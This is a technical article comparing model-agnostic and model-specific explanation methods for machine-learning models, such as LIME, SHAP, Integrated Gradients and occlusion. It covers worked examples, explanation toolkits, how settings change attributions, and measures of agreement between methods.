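# Comparing model-agnostic and model-specific explanation methods under one interface

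## What explanation methods compute and what access they need

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its inputs and describes what the model's output depended on. Researchers have published dozens of these methods since the early 2010s, and they fall into two groups by the access they need. Model-agnostic methods need only the model's outputs for inputs that the user chooses, while model-specific methods need something from inside the model, such as its gradients, its layers or the branches of its decision trees. Explanation toolkits are software libraries that run many methods of both kinds through one set of commands. Their users often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently.

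### Models, predictions and attributions

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ called features, and returns a number f(x), the prediction. For a bank, the features might be an applicant's income, age and number of open accounts, and the prediction might be an estimated risk of default. For a photograph, the features are pixel values and the prediction is a score for one class, such as "cat". A model that chooses among many classes returns one score per class, and an explanation usually deals with one score at a time.

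Training adjusts the parameters of f until its outputs on a set of labelled examples are close to the labels. The parameters are then fixed, and anyone who has the model can compute f for any input. They could also write out the full calculation, but a list of several million multiplications would not help a loan officer explain to an applicant why the bank refused the loan.

A feature attribution gives one number per feature for that feature's contribution to one prediction. In the loan example from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019), the numbers measure how much each feature influenced the decision on a specific applicant. The numbers usually have a sign. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue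 counts against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction.

The other main reason to ask for an attribution is to find faults that accuracy figures don't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on such data can score well in testing and be useless in a new hospital, but a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top reveals the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but the explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism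 class.

Attributions, which score individual features, are one kind of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have altered the output ("with £4,000 more income, the loan would have gone through"). A rule gives conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same, and an example-based explanation points to similar cases. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) describes attributions as the most common form, and most comparisons between methods concern them. They are easier to compare because two attributions of one prediction are lists of the same length.

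### Outputs only, or the inside of the model

Explanation methods that need only a model's outputs are flexible. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues that if the explanation treats the model as a black box, developers can use whatever model works best, including an arbitrary deep network. The same method can then be used on a neural network, a random forest (many decision trees that vote), or a commercial model that returns only scores over the internet. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) adds that one can compare different models by applying the same method to all of them.

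The main drawback of explaining a model through queries is computing time, since each query is a full run of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest from 5,000 queries, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of the image network Inception. Methods that choose their queries at random can also return somewhat different numbers on a second run.

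Model-specific methods avoid much of this computation. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, so back-propagation, the procedure used to compute derivatives during training, can compute the derivative of the output with respect to every input feature in one backward pass. This requires that the derivatives exist and that the user can access them. The output of a tree ensemble is flat almost everywhere and jumps at thresholds, so its derivatives are not useful for explanation, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi rule out Integrated Gradients for such models. Some methods apply to even fewer models. Grad-CAM, for instance, needs a network with a convolutional layer because it builds its heatmap from one.

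### Six methods and their formulas

Several of the methods below compare the input with a version where a feature is "absent". Most models cannot accept missing values, so these methods replace the feature with its value from a baseline b, a reference input that represents absence. The baseline is often a black image for image data and zeros or averages for numerical tables. Some methods use a set of reference inputs instead of one.

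**Occlusion** is the simplest. It replaces one feature with its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records the change:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

Occlusion measures how far the output falls when a single feature is removed. It is model-agnostic and needs one query per feature plus one for the original input. The idea comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which researchers moved a grey square across a photograph and watched the classifier's output to check whether the network had located the object or was using the background. The size of the square affects the resulting map. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found that the map centred on the main subject only with the larger patches.

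**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. First it describes the input by a list of on/off switches z′, one per word of a text or per patch of an image. It then switches off random subsets, runs the model on each altered copy z, and gives each copy a weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) that shrinks with its distance D from the original. Last, it looks for the linear function g that minimises

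Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where Ω is a penalty that keeps the number of features in g small. The coefficients of g are the attribution. They measure the slopes of the linear model that best imitates f on altered copies of the input, with the nearest copies counting most. The user has to choose the width σ, and it affects the result.

**Shapley values** come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

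φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

with the sum running over all sets S that leave out feature i. The formula looks worse than it is. Put the features in a random order, switch them on one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature i comes on; the Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is the best-known application to machine learning. They take v(S) to be the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. A simpler choice, which Sundararajan and Najmi name Baseline Shapley, sets every absent feature to its value in a single baseline.

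Exact computation needs v for all 2ⁿ subsets, more than a million for 20 features, so software mostly approximates. In SHAP, model-agnostic and model-specific methods can target the same quantity but compute it differently. Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs. It uses a LIME-style regression, which Lundberg and Lee proved returns Shapley values with one particular set of weights and no penalty. For a linear model with independent features, the coefficients give these values directly as wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Deep SHAP approximates them by passing quantities backwards through a neural network, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute them exactly in a reasonable time.

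**The gradient** is the plain derivative

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

and measures how fast the output changes per unit of a very small change in the feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw "saliency maps" of images from a single backward pass. Many such maps drop the sign and show only the size of the derivative. There is no baseline.

**Gradient times input** multiplies that rate by the value the feature actually has:

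φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient times input measures what the feature would contribute, relative to zero, if the model were linear with the slope it has at x. Ancona and colleagues show how this differs from the plain gradient with two investments that grow into a total capital C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more capital in the second investment. But if the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input is ($105,000, $10,000), and most of the final capital came from the first. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes calling the gradient "sensitivity" and the product "saliency", although the older term "saliency map" does not follow this distinction.

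**Integrated Gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addresses a weakness of both gradient measures. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both measures give the only feature no credit at all, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. The remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

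φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the change in output as all features move together from the baseline b to the input x. In the flat-function example, it attributes the full change of 1 to the feature. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness that Shapley values share. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line from b to x.

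On a linear model with a zero baseline, occlusion, Shapley values, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all return each feature's coefficient times its value. Their results differ when the function curves or features interact.

### One function worked through

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂² does both. At the input (2, 1), f = 2·1² = 2, and at the baseline (0, 0), f = 0.

- *Gradient.* The derivatives are ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂² and ∂f/∂x₂ = 2x₁x₂. At (2, 1) they equal 1 and 4.
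- *Gradient times input.* 2·1 = 2 for x₁, and 1·4 = 4 for x₂.
- *Integrated Gradients.* The points on the line are (2α, α). The first derivative there is α², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 1/3, and multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives 2/3. The second is 2·2α·α = 4α², whose integral is 4/3, and multiplying by x₂ = 1 leaves 4/3.
- *Shapley values.* Switch on x₁ first: the output goes from f(0, 0) = 0 to f(2, 0) = 0, so x₁ adds nothing, and x₂ then adds 2. In the other order f(0, 1) = 0, so x₂ adds nothing and x₁ adds 2. The averages are 1 and 1.
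- *Occlusion.* f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 2 for x₁, and f(2, 1) − f(2, 0) = 2 for x₂.

| Method | Access | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives at the input | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | derivatives at the input | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives along a line | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| Shapley values | outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | outputs | 2 | 2 | 4 |

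LIME has no single entry because its result depends on the settings. If it uses each of the four on/off combinations once, measures distance between those combinations, and applies no penalty, both features get 2/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). This value approaches 1, the Shapley result, as σ grows and 2, the occlusion result, as σ shrinks toward zero.

The five results differ, and researchers dispute whether any one of them is right. Neither feature has any effect without the other, so the whole output of 2 is a joint effect, which each formula divides differently. The Shapley value splits a product equally, while Integrated Gradients splits it in proportion to the exponents, here 1 to 2. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives this proportional split as a general rule and includes a more lopsided example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ at (2, 2), where Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100 parts in 101 and the Shapley value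 gives it half. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) works through the same product, x₁·x₂², with x₁ added. Its table has the same splits of the product and also shows the double counting in gradient times input, which credits the joint effect once to x₁ and twice to x₂.

### Two meanings of ground truth

The correct explanation is usually called the "ground truth", but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two meanings of the term. It can mean the features that cause the outcome in the world, or the features that influenced the model's prediction, whether or not the model learned anything true. In the hospital example, a patient's ID number does not cause disease, but if the model used the number, a correct explanation of the model has to give it weight. An explanation that listed only sensible symptoms would be wrong about the model.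 Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, refers to the second meaning.

The choice between the two can determine which version of a method is best. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two forms of Shapley value. The interventional form fills in absent features without regard to the present ones, while the observational form uses values that tend to occur with the present ones. The researchers trained a linear model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The interventional value for body mass index was zero, but the observational value was nonzero because body mass index correlates with features the model did use, including waist circumference.

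That credit is an error if the question is about the model. In a second test, on loan data, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking, so a refused applicant would want that one. The third test was about the world rather than the model. The researchers took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional one did. It better suits a biologist looking for genes to study, who has little interest in which of several correlated genes a particular model picked.

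They could count recovered genes only because they had defined the drug response themselves. An ordinary training set offers no such check on an explanation, because it records outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid, but not how much each feature contributed to a model's score. It couldn't record those contributions, since the data are usually older than the model, and two models trained on the same data can use different features to reach similar accuracy. Testing the model directly is also difficult. Measuring a feature's effect requires removing the feature, and on real data, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out, that usually means replacing it with another value, which can produce an input unlike anything in the training data.

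## How one interface runs many methods on the same model

In the mid-2010s, comparing two explanation methods usually meant getting two unrelated research programs to run on the same model. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *iNNvestigate neural networks!* that systematic comparison took so much effort because many methods had no reference implementation. Their library, iNNvestigate, ran nine methods for neural networks through one set of commands. No theory had established which of the nine was best, so they wanted people to compare them on real networks, and the library allowed "easy qualitative comparisons of methods". They called the output an "analysis" rather than an "explanation" and left the interpretation to the user.

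Later toolkits also aimed to make methods easy to compare. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) lists four design principles for their Microsoft library, the first of which is "Make it as easy as possible to compare multiple algorithms." Captum, a toolkit for models written in PyTorch, lets researchers "quickly benchmark their work against other existing algorithms", according to *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, its entry in the Python package index PyPI. *ExECG* (2026) describes a toolkit for models that read heart traces and gives easy comparison as a reason for its shared entry point. *Interpreto* (2025) extends the idea to language models. Most such libraries produce explanations but leave scoring largely to separate packages such as Quantus and OpenXAI.

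### From a trained model to a plot

Machine-learning frameworks use different prediction commands and data formats, so a toolkit first wraps the model in an object that always accepts the same command. In dalex, a library from Warsaw University of Technology, the user writes `Explainer(model, X, y)`, where X is a table of data and y holds the recorded outcomes. *dalex* (Baniecki, Kretowicz and colleagues, 2020) uses this object for scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost and H2O models. AIX360, IBM's toolkit, has one wrapper class for Keras models and another for PyTorch models. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) explains that developers can then write a new method once instead of once per framework.

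Next, each method has to get the access it needs. According to Salesforce's *Welcome to OmniXAI's documentation!*, the company's OmniXAI toolkit gives a model-agnostic method a prediction function, which takes the raw features and returns the model's output. It gives a model-specific method the model itself, a function that prepares the input and, optionally, a function that converts the output.

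The OmniXAI documentation labels most methods either "Black box" or "Torch or TF"; the second label means the method needs a network written in PyTorch or TensorFlow. SHAP, which is marked with an asterisk, works on any black-box model for tables but needs a PyTorch or TensorFlow network for images. SignXAI2, a toolkit for image and time-series models, checks for such limits in its 2025 interface, the *Unified API*. A single function, `explain(model, input_data, method)`, detects the model's framework and returns an error if the method is not available for that framework.

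The toolkit then converts the input into the numerical format the model requires. For tables, OmniXAI one-hot encodes each categorical column by default, replacing it with one 0/1 column per category. Photographs typically need resizing, often to 224 by 224 pixels, and their pixel values need rescaling.

Once the model and data are ready, the user calls a method by name. In iNNvestigate, `create_analyzer("name", model)` sets up the method, `fit` passes it training data if it needs any, and `analyze` runs it on the input. OmniXAI accepts a list of method names, such as LIME and SHAP, and runs them all.

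Libraries differ in how they implement the methods they offer. InterpretML builds on the original LIME and SHAP packages, following a principle its developers call "Stay true to the source". iNNvestigate expresses every method as a backward pass through the network's layers, and the developer supplies only the rule that differs between methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in proportion to their contributions. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is the gradient method inside a wrapper that adds the noise.

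Finally, the toolkit returns the results in one format and plots them. In dalex, every explanation has a `result` table and a `plot` command that can draw several explanations together. SWXAI, a library for forecasting solar flares and magnetic storms, returns an object containing the attributions, a summary of the settings and the figures.

Mervyn, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SWXAI*, produced three explanations both through SWXAI and directly on the underlying software: Grad-CAM on magnetic images of the Sun, occlusion on time series and SHAP on a table of storms. The direct versions took 12, 21 and 23 program statements, while SWXAI took 2 each time. The 21 included writing occlusion from scratch, since no library offered it for those time-series classifiers. The attributions matched exactly, and running times differed by less than two milliseconds. The wrapper therefore added no numerical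 error, but it would reproduce any fault in the underlying method.

### Coverage and upkeep

In *TSInterpret*, Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma (2022) sorted 21 explanation libraries by the access to the model that their methods need. Their list includes seven of the eight toolkits in the table below, omitting only SignXAI2. Five of the seven offered both model-agnostic and model-specific methods, while dalex offered only model-agnostic methods and iNNvestigate only model-specific ones.

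The list covered only libraries with some development in the previous year, and some have since been better maintained than others. *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7* (2026) records an InterpretML release on 14 March 2026, and pepy.tech's *dalex* records version 1.8.0 on 20 January. Anaconda's *captum* shows a package update on 17 April, although Captum's developers have retired its visual interface, Captum Insights. OpenTrain's *OmniXAI* records a code change on 2 June, which is weaker evidence of maintenance than a release.

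iNNvestigate looks dormant. Its latest release in GitHub's *Releases* is 2.1.2, which Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate* lists as more than two years old and which supports TensorFlow only up to version 2.14. SignXAI2 has narrowed. The 2025 interface took both PyTorch and TensorFlow models, but version 0.15.10 works with PyTorch alone, and PyPI's *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations* refers TensorFlow users to an older package. The position of AIX360 and Alibi Explain, a toolkit from the company Seldon, is less clear. KAA, a toolkit that runs other toolkits as plug-ins, includes AIX360 0.3.0 and Alibi 0.9.6, according to PyPI.

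In the table, "partial dependence" means a plot of the model's average prediction as one feature changes. DeepLift is a faster method related to Integrated Gradients.

| Toolkit | Access | Methods include | Works on | Upkeep in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNNvestigate | internals | gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LRP | TensorFlow image networks | apparently dormant |
| InterpretML | both | LIME, SHAP, partial dependence, readable models | tables | release in March |
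| dalex | outputs | Shapley values, LIME, partial dependence | tables | release in January |
| Captum | both | Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, Grad-CAM, occlusion | PyTorch models | package update in April |
| AIX360 | both | LIME, SHAP, contrastive explanations, rules | tables, text, images | unconfirmed |
| Alibi Explain | both | SHAP, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals, rules | tables, text, images | unconfirmed |
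| OmniXAI | both | LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, counterfactuals | tables, text, images, time series | code change in June |
| SignXAI2 | internals | gradient, gradient times input, LRP | PyTorch image and time-series networks | PyTorch only since 0.15.10 |

### Settings behind the common call

When a user changes only the method's name, the model, the input and the output format stay the same, but many other settings can change. OmniXAI's interface "hides all the details behind the explainers", which its documentation presents as a convenience. TSInterpret, the time-series toolkit of Höllig and colleagues, takes each method's defaults from the paper that introduced it. This is sensible for a single method, but a user who runs two methods side by side gets settings that different teams chose for different purposes.

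One such setting is the output to explain. The last layer of a classifier usually turns raw scores, or logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The standard example in Ecosyste.ms' *innvestigate*, a copy of the library's instructions, removes that layer and explains the largest logit, while OmniXAI lets the user add a conversion to probabilities. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a network scores two classes with the logits

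z_A = 5x₁ + x₂ and z_B = 5x₁

and the input is (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. Occlusion on the logit for A gives 5 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. But the probability of A depends only on the difference between the logits, which is x₂. Occlusion on the probability gives x₁ nothing and gives x₂ 0.23, the fall from 0.73 to 0.50. The logit result explains why the score for A is high, and the probability result explains why the model prefers A to B.

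Methods may also divide the input differently. On a photograph, LIME scores patches, gradient methods score every pixel in every colour channel, and Grad-CAM scores the cells of a coarse grid. To plot these results together, a program has to combine scores or spread them over more pixels. The iNNvestigate example adds up the three colour channels of each pixel, so a pixel with attributions of +0.4 for red, 0 for green and −0.4 for blue gets a total of zero. The same pixel would get 0.8 if the program took absolute values first, which SignXAI2 offers as an option. The iNNvestigate example then divides the whole map by its largest absolute value, which makes a map of tiny attributions look as vivid as a map of large ones.

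Plots can also be misread when only some methods return negative values. In TSInterpret, one method returns values from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 1. Höllig and colleagues gave them different colour maps because a shared one would carry "a high risk of misinterpreting results".

The baseline can change without anyone choosing a new one. Image preparation often subtracts the average colour of a large image collection from each photograph. An array of zeros is a black image before that step and a uniform patch of average colour after it, so two methods that both use "zeros" may compare the photograph with different images. SHAP instead uses a set of background rows, which users often replace with cluster averages to save time. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, avoided this on census data where each occupation had a whole-number code. An average of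 the codes would be a fraction, which the model would have treated as a person with no occupation.

Approximate methods also need a number of samples or steps. Captum's introductory example runs several methods on a toy network with three input features. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift both give −0.59, −1.55 and −1.01 for the features of one example. GradientShap, a relative of SHAP that averages gradients at random points between the input and randomly drawn baselines, gives −0.15, −1.62 and −1.58. It used only four samples and added noise to the input, so the difference reflects the settings as well as the method.

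For some methods, Captum also returns a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in the model's output from baseline to input. For Integrated Gradients on the toy network, the delta was below one millionth. A delta that small means Captum approximated the integral well for the chosen baseline, whether or not that baseline was sensible.

By default, the most popular LIME package for tables sorts every continuous feature into quartiles before fitting its linear model, so its coefficient for age describes membership in an age group. The most popular KernelSHAP package by default runs a feature selection that can set some attributions to exactly zero. Patel turned both defaults off, but the results still had different units. SHAP values were in units of probability, while LIME coefficients were slopes per standard deviation of the training data.

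Saving the settings makes such differences traceable. SWXAI stores them with each explanation, and TSInterpret lets users read them as attributes of the method. KAA also gives users guidance on what each parameter does.

### What binning one feature does to SHAP and LIME

Toolkits place data preparation between the user's table and the model, and Patel tested how much one ordinary preparation step can matter. He trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 people from a 1994 US census extract to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Then, without retraining the forest, he replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age bin before passing the data to it. He used 3, 5 or 10 bins, which either were equally wide or held equal numbers of people. With three equally wide bins, every age under 41.3 became 29.2.

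Patel used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain the same 120 predictions in every condition. Because both methods sample at random, he ran each several times on the original data and used how much the attributions typically varied between runs as the noise level. The table shows the median change in the attribution for age after binning, divided by that noise level.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
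| 3, equally wide | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equally wide | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10, equally wide | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equally full | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, equally full | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equally full | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's attribution moved by more than its noise in all six conditions, but LIME's did so only with three bins. A value below 1 means that someone comparing two ordinary LIME runs could not have told the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have affected LIME, because Patel compared binned and original data with the same random draws but measured noise across different draws.

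After Patel rescaled both methods' attributions to shares of their total, binning changed KernelSHAP's attributions 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. But LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as KernelSHAP's between repeated runs, so LIME was not more stable overall.

Patel also showed that KernelSHAP was responding to a real change in the input. The method only ever gives the model mixtures of two rows, the person's own and a background row. Rounding the age after mixing gives the same row as rounding it in both rows beforehand. If q is the rounding step and B the set of background rows, then

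KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

exactly, and a numerical check found a difference of zero. KernelSHAP on the binned pipeline is thus the original forest explained for a person of a slightly different age, against a background of slightly different people. The equation does not hold for LIME, which fits a straight line in the original ages to a model that now changes in steps.

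That line may smooth away the steps, which could explain LIME's weaker response. Another possible cause is that Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any change in the output must change at least one feature's value, while LIME can absorb the change in its linear model's constant term. LIME's noise may also hide an effect of similar size. The experiment could not separate these three possible causes.

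The usual checks would have missed this. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people, and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model ranks people, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet for 45 to 94% of the people, depending on the bins, KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by much more than the noise while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's own measure of fit barely changed. It rose from about 0.55 to 0.62 when Patel turned LIME's internal binning back on, because binned features were easier to fit.

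The order of the features hardly changed, and in the median case the top three were the same in every condition, so a user who reads only the top of the list would not have noticed a difference. But a user who compares the sizes of the SHAP and LIME values for age could mistake the effect of binning for a disagreement about the model. The evidence comes from one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the ratios may not hold for others.

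### Checking KernelSHAP against TreeSHAP

When a model-agnostic and a model-specific method disagree, it is rarely possible to tell from the numbers alone whether either is wrong. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are an exception on tree models. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values exactly, while KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of feature subsets when there are more than a few features. If both methods target the same Shapley values and the code is correct, any difference beyond rounding is an error in KernelSHAP's estimate.

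*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) describes a toolkit whose SHAP command uses TreeSHAP on tree models and KernelSHAP on other models. A user who compares a forest with a neural network is therefore comparing exact values from TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP estimates that can vary between runs. On the forest, however, the user could run both methods and measure KernelSHAP's error against the exact values.

For a fair check, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP have to explain the same output, either logit or probability, and KernelSHAP's feature selection has to be off. They also have to treat absent features the same way, and TreeSHAP has two versions that differ in this. One fills in absent features from background rows, as KernelSHAP does. The other needs no background rows because it follows both branches at a split on an absent feature and weights them by how many training examples went each way.

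A small tree shows the difference. It returns 10 if x₁ and x₂ both equal 1, returns 0 otherwise, and tests x₁ first. Of its eight training examples, three are (0, 0), one is (0, 1), one is (1, 0) and three are (1, 1). The average output is 30/8 = 3.75, and the prediction to explain is the 10 at (1, 1). The model's output with only some features present is then:

| Features present | Absent values from the eight rows | Absent values from branch counts |
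|---|---|---|
| none | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| x₁ only | 5 | 7.5 |
| x₂ only | 5 | 5 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

The columns differ only when x₁ is present and x₂ is absent. Among all eight rows, half have x₂ = 1, which gives 5. Among the four examples that reached the test on x₂, three had x₂ = 1, which gives 7.5. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can come on, the background version gives

φ₁ = ½[(5 − 3.75) + (10 − 5)] = 3.125

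and the same for x₂. The branch-count version gives 4.375 to x₁ and 1.875 to x₂. Both pairs add up to 6.25, the prediction minus the average, and both are exact Shapley values for the same tree.

KernelSHAP with those eight rows as its background returns exactly 3.125 for each feature, because with two features it can try every subset. A user who compared this result with the branch-count version's would mistake a difference in definition for estimation error. The branch-count version's higher value for x₁ also depends on the order of the tree's tests. If the tree tested x₂ first, it would compute the same function, but the branch-count version would swap the two values.

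Comparing KernelSHAP with TreeSHAP under matching settings can reveal errors that checking the sum of the attributions cannot. KernelSHAP forces its estimates to add up, so the sum was correct to within rounding error in all 3,240 of Patel's explanations, even though the individual attributions varied from run to run. TreeSHAP gives an exact value for each feature, so the user can increase the number of KernelSHAP samples until the estimates are close enough to those values.

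A close match validates the estimate for that tree model. It doesn't show that a Shapley value is the right measure of a feature's contribution, or that the background rows suit the user's question. If both methods use the same unsuitable background, their results will match but still be unsuitable. The match also doesn't directly validate estimates for a neural network, where TreeSHAP doesn't apply and the number of samples that was enough for the forest may be too small.

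## The view that methods should be compared side by side, and what agreement shows

TreeSHAP provides exact values to check KernelSHAP against, but most pairs of methods have no such reference. Developers therefore often run several methods on the same prediction, treating agreement as a reason to trust the explanation and investigating if the results differ. Investigating a difference is easier to justify than trusting agreement, because methods that share an assumption can agree and both be wrong.

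### What a second method can reveal

A single attribution does not show which of its numbers reflect the model and which reflect the method. For example, a gradient of zero may mean that the model ignores the feature, or only that its output is flat at that input. Distinguishing these cases requires a second method, such as Integrated Gradients.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) argues for comparison and presents an interface that shows several explanations of one random forest side by side. The interface displays attributions from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as heatmaps, with one row per feature and one column per range of values. Each cell also has a square whose size depends on how many of the forest's own if-then rules use that range.

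The test used German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, and a forest that classified about 76% of 300 held-out applicants correctly. All three attribution methods linked savings under 100 Deutschmarks to bad credit risk, as did many rules. For "other installment plans", the three attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect. A user who had run only SHAP and LIME would have seen complete agreement on that feature and had no reason to look further.

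The rules are not ground truth for the attributions, though. A split deep in a tree adds to the rule count even if few applicants reach it, so a feature that hardly affects the predictions can have a large square. The user can use the mismatch to decide where to look, and the cause may be the way the interface counts rules.

The methods disagreed about age in a different way. TreeSHAP and LIME linked the youngest applicants to higher risk and several older groups to lower risk, but KernelSHAP was close to neutral for everyone except the youngest. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that the effect of age is weaker or depends more on the method. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both compute Shapley values, so a gap between them on the same forest more likely comes from their settings or from KernelSHAP's sampling. Those are worth checking before drawing any conclusion about age.

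Kathirgamanathan and colleagues treat agreement across methods as evidence that a pattern is "not an artifact of one particular technique". They add that agreement doesn't mean the model is correct, fair or causally valid. Their evidence that the comparison helps people is thin. Users judge agreement by eye, and only three experts tried the interface, which wasn't compared with another tool. All three thought it would help them avoid trusting a model too much. One agreed that they understood why the model made a prediction, and two were unsure.

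### Six measures of agreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies, all of whom used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two (88%) almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited through the companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists, so these percentages describe specialists, and data scientists in general may compare methods less often.

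All but one of the 25 treated the raw values of different methods as incomparable, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They compared which features ranked highest, the order and signs of those features, and the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. One of them described two explanations of the same loan denial in which bankruptcy counted toward denial in one and against it in the other.

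Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The first four look only at the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when ranking them. If T_A and T_B are the top-k sets of explanations A and B, feature agreement is

|T_A ∩ T_B| / k

and the next three count only those shared features that also match in rank, in sign, or in both. The last two measures use the order of all the features, or of a set the user picks.

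For example, suppose that two methods explain a predicted risk of default as follows:

- A: income −5, debts +4, age −3, accounts +2, years in job −1
- B: income +0.6, accounts +0.5, debts +0.4, age −0.3, years in job −0.2

With k = 3, the top features are income, debts and age for A and income, accounts and debts for B. The two lists share income and debts. Income has the same rank in both but opposite signs, while debts has the same sign but different ranks. The last column of the table gives the average score when both the order and the signs are random.

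| Measure | What it counts | A and B | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | shared top-k features | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | shared, with the same rank | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | shared, with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared, with the same rank and sign | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the two orders | 0.70 | 0 |
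| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here the squared differences add up to 6, which gives 0.70. The correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, while the other five measures run from 0 to 1.

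A toolkit could therefore report agreement between A and B anywhere from 0 to 0.80, depending on the measure. The two measures with the highest scores ignore signs, so their scores don't reflect that income lowers the risk in A and raises it in B. Two lists of three features out of five must share at least one, and the random column shows that a feature agreement of 0.67 is barely better than chance.

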